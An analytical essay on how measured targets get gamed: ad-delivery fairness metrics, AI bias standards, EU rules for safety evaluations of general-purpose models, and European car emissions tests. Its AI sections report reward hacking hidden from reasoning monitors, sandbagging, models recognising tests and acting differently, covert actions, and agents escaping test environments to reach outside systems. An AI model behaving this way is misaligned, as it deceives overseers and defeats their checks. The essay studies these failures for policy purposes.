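Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse, a consultancy proposed and paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, recalculated the results and matched Meta's figures exactly. The match is limited evidence, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found the results sensitive to how Meta estimates race, but it judged Meta's approach reasonable.

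Better evidence that the system reduces the variance the settlement measures comes from outsiders who bought ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In each of the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

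The numerical targets seem to have mattered. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system, and Meta later applied it voluntarily to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested the housing, job and credit labels on an ad for a hair product. With no label, 60–65% of its showings went to Black users. The housing label reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated Black share of the eligible audience, while the job and credit labels reduced it only to 55–60%. The test used one ad with three repeats, but it is unusually direct evidence that a company's fix works best where someone checks the results.

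Reducing the variance did not bring housing ads to more people. With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. The settlement has no target for reach or cost. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget equally between groups. This generally reached more people in every group for the same money, so the loss came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

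Imana and colleagues raise two further doubts about the metric. It counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight. Meta may let 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit for race, and if those were the biggest ones, they could account for most showings. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all showings. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement would allow this, but not that Meta has exploited it.

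Under this formula, an ad can also pass while excluding a small group entirely. If a group makes up 4% of the eligible audience and never sees the ad, the variance is 4%, which is within even the stricter limit, although the impact ratio would be zero. The 10% limit is looser than the four-fifths rule for large groups too. A split of 40 to 60 between two equal groups meets the limit, but its impact ratio is 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

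### Who chooses the metric in the new bias standards

The drafters of AI standards have mostly avoided setting a single metric like New York's or Meta's. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers software that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number. ISO/IEC describes it as a set of techniques for treating "unwanted bias" throughout a system's life. The standard places acceptance criteria in its first stage, before design begins. According to a seller's summary, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024), product managers and procurement teams are expected to define these criteria. For definitions and metrics, TS 12791 draws on an earlier technical report, TR 24027, which Smith (2023) summarises in *Operationalising AI bias standards*. TR 24027 offers several metrics, including equal selection rates and equal treatment of suitable candidates.

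The European draft, prEN 18283, is meant to support the AI Act and covers bias in data and models. CEN-CENELEC says it includes measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The company that sells the tool and the employer that uses it therefore have a large say in which differences count as bias, much as providers set their own risk criteria under the European risk management draft.

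The choice of metric can decide which fix passes, as it did with accuracy and recall. In the hiring example, both fixes brought the ratio of selection rates to 0.80. If the vendor instead had to compare the shares of suitable women and men who make the shortlist, the retrained tool would pass with a ratio of 0.85 (68% to 80%), and the tool with the dropped feature would fail with a ratio of 0.60 (48% to 80%). A vendor that has already dropped the feature will prefer to report selection rates.

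## Safety evaluations of general-purpose models

A hiring tool does one job, whereas a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT can write software, answer medical questions or help someone plan an attack. Its developer has to run many different tests, and benefits when the model does badly on some of them. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, the lab needs fewer safeguards against that use, but a low score may also mean that the testers didn't try very hard.

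### The EU code of practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The EU's code of practice describes how developers can meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), names four risks that each of them must assess:

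- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large groups of people or important decision-makers

Developers also have to look for other risks, for example to public health or democracy.

For the four named risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and decides which are acceptable. The developer therefore sets its own pass mark, as under the European drafts for high-risk systems, but it must justify the mark and include a safety margin. The code is much stricter about how the developer tests.

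The code's most important rule on testing concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can give the model tools, more time to reason, better instructions or extra training. Their methods must be at least state-of-the-art and must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The methods must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools it will have in normal use.

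Elicitation can decide whether a model reaches a tier. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the lab's next tier starts at 50%. If the lab counts single attempts, the model stays well below the tier. But a criminal could try five times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Labs have a reason to score a model on a single attempt at each task, because a higher score could move it into the next tier, which may require expensive safeguards. That choice is hard to defend when the lab has a duty to match the efforts of likely misusers, who can try more than once. Some labs already count repeated attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, mentions weapons tests scored on five attempts.

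Testers should, where appropriate, have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Otherwise, a lab could train its model to refuse questions about weapons and present the refusals as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The lab also has to test its safeguards, including against people who try to break them.

### Outside evaluators and reports

The code requires outside evaluators as well as the lab's own team. They should have enough time, and 20 business days is suitable for most tests. The lab may not store or analyse the outside evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train on their questions. But the lab appoints these evaluators, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has held a workshop on which evaluators should count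 as qualified and independent, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A lab can go without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is when it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

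The other case is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the lab must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This saves labs from repeating work, but it gives them a reason to choose light-weight tests on which the new model shows little improvement. The code permits minor increases in capability, and a model that has completed the lab's full assessment can serve as the next reference. Several minor increases could therefore add up to a large one without an outsider testing any of the models, unless someone compares the latest model with the original.

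Before release, the lab sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead, all relevant test results and the elicitation methods it used. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If 1% of outputs are dangerous, five random samples have a 4.9% chance of including one. With 300 samples, the chance is 95%.

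The code also requires labs to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with few safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Labs normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Legal standing and enforcement

The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following it does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard can. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign and that Meta had refused. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements.

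Those requirements have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU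 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The rules on the procedure for fines were still in draft in October (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

Two incidents have since tested how far the law reaches. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The code calls for developers to manage risks during development, before a model reaches the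 market. If the Act doesn't cover that period, testing could be both the most dangerous stage and the least regulated.

### AILuminate, a benchmark with hidden questions

The code does not prescribe particular test questions. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, has written some for everyday chatbot safety. Ghosh and colleagues describe its benchmark in *AILuminate* (2025).

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five are mainly physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy violations and breaches of intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal), depend more on context.

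Version 1.0 has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons has published 1,200 of those openly. It keeps the other half hidden for the official test. Several language models, trained to recognise violations, grade the answers together, because people could not read 12,000 answers for every product.

The grade depends mostly on how the product compares with a reference built from the safest results of small models with downloadable weights. The table assumes the reference gives violating answers to 240 (2%) of the 12,000 hidden prompts.

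| Grade | Rule | Violating answers, if the reference has 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 12 or fewer |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | 13 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 720 |

Grading on a scale gives labs more reason to keep improving than a single pass mark does, but the gaps between grades are uneven. A lab whose model gives 125 violating answers has to eliminate six to move up a grade, while a lab whose model gives 115 has to eliminate 103.

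The automated grader's mistakes matter most for the top grade, "excellent". If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe product would appear to have 120 violations and could never earn that grade. These mistakes affect the lower grades less, because the grader makes the same kind of mistake on the reference. A developer could also raise its score by learning which violations the grader misses, so MLCommons has good reason to withhold both the grader and the hidden prompts from developers.

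Hiding the prompts stops a developer from memorising the answers, which a provider in China could do with its own question bank, but the developer can still train on thousands of practice prompts of the same kind. When a product runs on its developer's own computers, the hidden prompts pass through those computers during the test, so keeping them secret also depends on trusting the developer. The code's ban on storing outside evaluators' test runs addresses the same weakness.

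Keeping the prompts hidden does not make up for what the test leaves out. AILuminate does not check whether models answer harmless requests, so it rewards blanket refusal. Its prompts are plain requests, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a model handles users who disguise theirs. A test of single answers also provides little evidence about an agent that works for hours with access to the internet.

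ISO and IEC are developing a more general series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, came out in 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document for fields that are still changing. It applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. Under those standards, testers are to plan around the product's risks, but there is no pass mark for a chatbot. ISO and IEC have also planned parts on verification and validation, red teaming, and generative systems that take text prompts and produce text. The last two could matter more for labs, because developers who sign the EU code may rely on international standards where those cover its provisions.

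### What happens when developers train towards the measure

Familiar test material can make a model look better than it is. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models descriptions of software bugs and asked which file contained each bug, without showing them the code. The best result was 76% on a well-known public benchmark and 53% on projects outside it. The gap suggests that the models had partly memorised the benchmark's projects, though the projects may also differ in difficulty.

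Keeping the exact questions secret solves only part of this problem. Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When the researchers increased the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The votes reflect what users like rather than what is safe, but a lab could train a model towards the style of a safety test in the same way.

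Google produced a clearer case by accident while developing Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Models trained by trial and error sometimes learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that only passes the test cases. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to this written reasoning.

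According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

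If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, which might have risen anyway as training went on. The run was not part of any production model.

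If a standard required labs to keep a model's mentions of cheating below a certain level, a lab could easily comply by training the model not to mention cheating. The lab would then lose one of its better ways of detecting cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do well in a test because it detects that it is in one. Test prompts often have telltale features, such as an implausibly easy chance to steal a password. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, which means that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Models have become much more capable since, so current ones would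 probably score higher.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues' *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an attempt to train OpenAI models not to deceive or secretly break rules. In the tests, the rate of such covert actions by the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The training probably helped, but some of the improvement may disappear in real use, and the test results don't show how much.

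Developers now check for this problem in their own evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. In more recent work, Anthropic again found signs of test recognition in some runs, and chose its main case studies from transcripts where the model did not mention being tested. Choosing transcripts this way is sensible but not enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The Google accident is a reason for particular care. A lab that penalised phrases such as "this looks like a test" could lower the percentage in its system card while the model recognised tests as often as before.

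### A defeat device that nobody designed

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares such behaviour to Volkswagen's emissions software. Under his definition, an AI system contains a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

- **Discriminator:** some feature of the input occurs at a different rate in tests than in real use.
- **Concealed swap:** the system behaves differently when that feature is present, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
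- **Gap:** the system does better in the test than in use, by the test's own stated criterion.

In symbols, the gap condition is

E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0

where φ is the score on the stated criterion and E is its average. A chatbot that refuses 98% of harmful requests in a test and 90% in use has a gap of eight percentage points. A safety filter that openly refuses a suspicious request is not a defeat device, because the system declares what it is doing.

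Ferrara's examples include an engineered case. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Chatbot Arena, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version to the public. Chatbot Arena later published the comparisons and changed its submission policy.

The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the result, which is reasonable for learned behaviour. Training usually takes place in artificial settings that resemble tests. It may not favour a model that behaves well everywhere over one that behaves well only in those settings, because both earn the same reward.

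The definition may be too broad, though. Ferrara wants to exclude models that simply do worse on unfamiliar inputs. But a model might, for example, handle short questions better than long ones and be tested mostly on short ones. Length then differs between test and use, changes the model's behaviour and is undeclared, and the test score is too high. This case meets all three conditions, but it is better described as a badly chosen sample. Ferrara's proposed detection method helps to separate the cases. Testers change one kind of cue at a time, such as the format of the prompt or signs that someone is watching, and see whether behaviour changes sharply.

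Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind post, awareness of a test sometimes made models act more safely and sometimes less safely. In some cases the model took the scenario for a test of its ability to deceive, and tried to pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage. These cues made the models look worse, unlike a defeat device, which improves a product's test results.

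Test recognition is also harder to remove from a model than from a car, because a lab, unlike a carmaker, has no detection code to delete. If the lab trains against the obvious cues, the model may come to rely on subtler ones. Requiring labs to measure and report the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use therefore makes more sense than banning test recognition outright. The EU code partly addresses the problem by listing the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of risk and requiring labs to minimise deception during tests.

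### Staying out of the strictest category

A developer can also avoid these tests by keeping its model outside the rules that call for them. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of the AI Act but defeats its purpose. They divide it into three tiers:

| Tier | What the company tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
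| Scope | Stay outside the Act altogether | Add a person who approves the software's advice, then argue that the system is not autonomous |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Present a commercial project as scientific research or open source |
| Categories | Fall into a less regulated class | Design the product to avoid the label that brings the heaviest duties |

Yew and colleagues illustrate the third tier with a 2001 Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. The forms of avoidance they describe are mostly predictions, since they found little documented avoidance of the Act so soon after it came into force.

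For general-purpose models, the label to avoid is "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Yew and colleagues cite earlier criticism of compute thresholds as a measure that companies can game. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

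6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just under the line. The developer could stop there and improve the product by letting the model reason for longer on each question, which adds computing in use rather than in training.

Developers whose models are close to the training-compute threshold have the most reason to stay below it. By training slightly less, they could save the cost of outside evaluators and a full report to the AI Office without making their models any safer. This would be risky, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough. It would be no use to the largest labs, whose leading models are far above the threshold.

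## Car emissions tests and the gap between laboratory and road

Checking an AI safety score against real harm is difficult, but anyone with a car's fuel receipts and mileage can check its official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figure, because burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of CO₂. Researchers have compared official and road figures for millions of European cars, so they can estimate how much of the improvement in test results also occurred on the road.

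In 2009 the EU set binding CO₂ limits for new cars. Each carmaker has to keep the average official CO₂ emissions of the cars it sells below a target or pay a fine. Until 2017 the official figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC).

### A fixed drive on rollers

In the NEDC, the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a speed trace, a graph of the required speed at every second. The trace lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 km. It had four identical rounds of gentle town driving and one faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. The required speed was zero for almost a quarter of the time.

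The rollers had to resist the wheels as much as air and road would. Kadijk and Ligterink (2012), in *Road load determination of passenger cars*, explain how carmakers found the right setting. On a test track, a driver took the warmed-up car to 130 km/h, shifted into neutral and let it slow down. In one example, a 1,700 kg car takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h and loses about 158,000 joules of energy. The rollers therefore have to absorb

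158,000 / 8.35 ≈ 19 kilowatts

at around 120 km/h. If the car took one second longer to slow down, the figure would be 17 kilowatts, and the engine would burn less fuel in the laboratory. The carmaker usually ran this coast-down test itself, so it had good reason to look for the extra second.

### Lawful ways to lower the figure

The rules left many details open. Kadijk and Ligterink, who worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO, list several that a carmaker could use.

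| Stage | What the carmaker could do | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Coast-down | Fit tyres that roll easily, adjust the wheels, stop the brakes from rubbing | The rollers resist less |
| Coast-down | Choose a track with a smooth surface or a helpful slope | The rollers resist less |
| Before the roller test | Charge the battery fully | The engine spends less fuel on charging it |
| Before the roller test | Keep the car in a warm room | The engine starts with less friction |
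| Paperwork | Subtract 4% from the measured result | The figure falls with no change to the car |

To measure the effect, Kadijk and Ligterink repeated the coast-down with ordinary cars, mostly from a rental fleet. In six recent models, the realistic resistance was on average 37% higher than the carmakers' settings. In two older versions of the same models, it was only 19% higher, which suggests that carmakers used more of the freedom the test allowed over time.

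They then tested five cars on rollers. Even with the carmakers' own settings, the cars emitted 12% more CO₂ than their official figures. With realistic settings the excess was 23%, so a car rated at 130 g/km would emit about 160. Five cars are a small sample, but TNO (2016) also found an excess of 20 g/km on the rollers alone when it followed the official procedure.

The NEDC also influenced which technologies were worth fitting. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stands still, did very well because the test included so much standing, but it saves much less for somebody who drives mostly on motorways. The laboratory left the air conditioning off, so a carmaker gained nothing in the test from a more efficient air conditioner. Stop-start saves some fuel in town, and easy-rolling tyres save fuel everywhere if the customer's car has them too, but a sloping test track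 saves the customer no fuel.

### How the gap grew

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tracked the gap for years, defining it as the percentage by which road emissions exceed the official figure. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average gap rose from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017.

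The table uses their estimates from just one source, Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their fuel purchases.

| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated road CO₂ (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over the whole period, while road emissions fell by only 10%. People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but the results agree well with a German survey designed to represent the population.

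Several patterns suggest that the test caused the gap. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which then had to be tested again. A change in how people drive would not follow that schedule. Official figures improved by about 1% a year before the binding limits and about 3% a year afterwards, while the gap widened. The gap stopped growing after 2015, when carmakers had met that year's target and the next one was still some way off. Tietge and colleagues also consider other explanations for the pause, including that carmakers had used up most of the loopholes and that customers were buying fewer diesels, which tend to have larger gaps.

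### How much was real, and who gained

*Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) examines the European car market from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14% in response to the new standard. Reynaert found that carmakers adopted new technology and gamed the test, rather than selling more small cars or making their models lighter and less powerful. In the Spritmonitor estimates, official emissions also fell by about 14% between 2007 and 2011, while road emissions fell by about 7%, which suggests that roughly half of the improvement was real.

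Reynaert then modelled how buyers choose cars and how carmakers set prices, to add up the standard's gains and losses. The standard missed its target of an 18% cut in CO₂, and its costs to buyers and carmakers outweighed its benefits, including those from lower emissions. With a better test, carmakers would have needed more expensive technology, and both they and buyers would have lost more. But Reynaert estimates that emissions would have fallen enough further to make the policy worth its cost.

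Tietge and colleagues estimated that false fuel figures cost an average customer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, nevertheless concluded that buyers gained overall from gaming. They used records of fuel purchases and odometer readings to measure the growth in gaming, then simulated its effects on the market. Gaming misleads people into choosing the wrong car, but it costs carmakers less than real engineering, and because they compete, they pass much of the saving on in lower prices. Under many plausible assumptions, the simulated benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from bad choices.

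The two results are consistent, because a customer could have avoided the unexpected €400 only by buying a car with better technology, at a higher price. Gaming harms the people who live with the extra emissions, whether or not they buy a car, and it also harms honest carmakers. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that an emissions policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest. A carmaker that reported realistic figures would have had to spend more than its competitors to meet the same target.

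### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen broke the law to evade a strict American limit on a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. In the agreed statement of facts, it admitted that its staff had realised they could not design a diesel engine that both met the limit and attracted enough American customers. Instead, they wrote software that ran the emissions controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road.

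The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the detection method in its notice of violation of September 2015. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A test is easy to recognise because the car follows a published speed trace on rollers while nobody turns the steering wheel. Engineers added the steering check later to make the software better at recognising a test. Some customers' cars had developed faults, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system.

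Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the ICCT, exposed the difference by fitting portable analysers to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads, mostly in California. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for NOx and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both cars had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so.

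Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but California's regulator found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the emissions tests. The EPA said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

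The CO₂ gap could grow without such software. If a carmaker used easy-rolling tyres for the coast-down test, the engine controls still worked the same way in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen's engineers intended their cars to behave differently in tests, whereas some AI models do so without their developers intending it.

A third group of cars was harder to classify. Many European diesels reduced their NOx controls in cold or hot weather, and their makers said this protected the engine. In one design, the controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C, while the NEDC took place at 20 to 30°C. The software did not have to detect a test, because test temperatures always fell inside the range. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that such a design was a defeat device, which the law allows only under narrow conditions. National authorities had approved such cars for years before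 the ruling.

### A new cycle, a road test and a fuel meter

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The new test still uses rollers and a fixed trace, but the trace lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The car stands still only about 13% of the time. The WLTP also has tighter rules for tyres, vehicle weight and the coast-down. In an amendment, the EU (2018) added a method to correct results for some of the remaining tolerances, to keep carmakers from exploiting them.

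The change of test gave carmakers a reason to seek high WLTP results, because the targets for 2025 were percentage cuts from a starting point measured under the WLTP. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that carmakers planned to test cars under both procedures, with a low NEDC result to meet the current target and an inflated WLTP result to make the next one easier. It calculated that adding 10 g/km to the starting point would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead of the values carmakers declared.

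The EU added a test of real driving emissions for NOx. A car carries a portable analyser on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, through town, country and motorway driving. The drive has no fixed speed trace, so software has much more trouble recognising it as a test. On the road, a car may emit up to the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. The limit for diesels is 80 mg/km and the first factor was 2.1, so a diesel could emit 168 mg/km and pass. The EU later cut the factor in steps to 1.1, which allows 88 mg/km. The margin is meant to cover the measurement error of portable equipment, but the larger initial margin also gave carmakers time to adapt.

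A trip counts towards a car's road test result only if it meets conditions on matters such as route and driving style. TNO (2017) checked 252 trips and found that the general conditions excluded a third of them, and more specific conditions excluded close to 60% of the rest. The test still seems to have worked well. The TRUE Initiative, which the ICCT helped to found, measured far less NOx at the roadside from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. To pass, carmakers had to fit controls that worked outside the laboratory.

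The road test sets no limit for CO₂. Instead, new cars since 2021 have carried a meter that records fuel use and mileage over the car's lifetime. Carmakers and national authorities collect the readings, mostly during repairs and inspections. The latest dataset from the EU's environment agency, the EEA, covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. The meters are a form of in-use testing with very high coverage, and the carmaker can't choose the driver, the route or the weather.

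### Whether the gap closed

For conventional cars, the WLTP narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared both tests on cars from 2018 in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, again with Spritmonitor data. The gap was 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the WLTP. The WLTP gap has since risen to about 12%. Meter readings from nearly 8 million cars show a larger gap of 18% for cars from 2021 and 19% for those from 2023, probably because they include more company cars. The gap also varies by brand, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat, so a buyer who compares official figures can still pick the car that uses more fuel on the road.

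At first, a more realistic test mostly raised the official figures without making the cars cleaner. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from all new cars fell by 28%, while their road emissions fell by 15%. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%. Almost all of the reduction on the road came from people buying electric cars.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

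Plug-in hybrids account for a large part of the remaining difference. They run on a battery that the owner can charge from a socket, and on petrol or diesel when it is empty. The WLTP measures emissions in both modes and combines them as

official CO₂ = *u* × *B* + (1 − *u*) × *P*

where *B* is emissions in battery mode, *P* is emissions once the battery is empty, and *u* is the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume takes place in battery mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km otherwise. With a utility factor of 85%, its official figure is 24 g/km. If the owner actually drives 30% of the distance in battery mode, the true figure is 112. It gets worse if the engine also runs in battery mode. Researchers cited in the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* found that engines burned fuel over almost a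 third of the distance in that mode, because the electric motors were too weak to work alone. If the car emitted 50 g/km in battery mode, the total would be 127.

Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures, and those from 2023 emitted 401% more. The gap widened again for 2024 models, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which uses meter readings from 220,000 cars. The 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the test. Conventional cars averaged 169 g/km on the road. In one year, the plug-in hybrids' official figure fell by 15% while their road emissions rose by 5%.

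The formula helps explain how both could happen. The utility factor depends on the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never charges it. The figure doesn't fall if the carmaker persuades more owners to plug in, for instance by working with employers who pay for their staff's petrol but not for their electricity at home. The bigger battery is a test-specific fix unless the owner charges it, in which case it also cuts emissions on the road.

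The official figure also affects how many electric cars a carmaker has to sell. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 as 93.6 g/km, with a fine of €95 per car for each gram above a carmaker's own target. A company that sold one plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km for every petrol car rated at 163 would average 93.5 and just meet the EU-wide target. With the gaps described above, the same two cars would average about 170 on the road.

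The EU lowered the utility factors in 2025 and planned a second cut. TNO (2025) estimated that the new factors would reduce the gap from around 300% to about 200% in 2027. The carmakers' association ACEA lobbied to cancel the second cut, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. On 28 November 2026, one day before the cut was due to take effect, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourages longer ranges. A longer range lets owners drive further on electricity if they charge the car, but the Reuters report names too little charging as a main reason for the gap.

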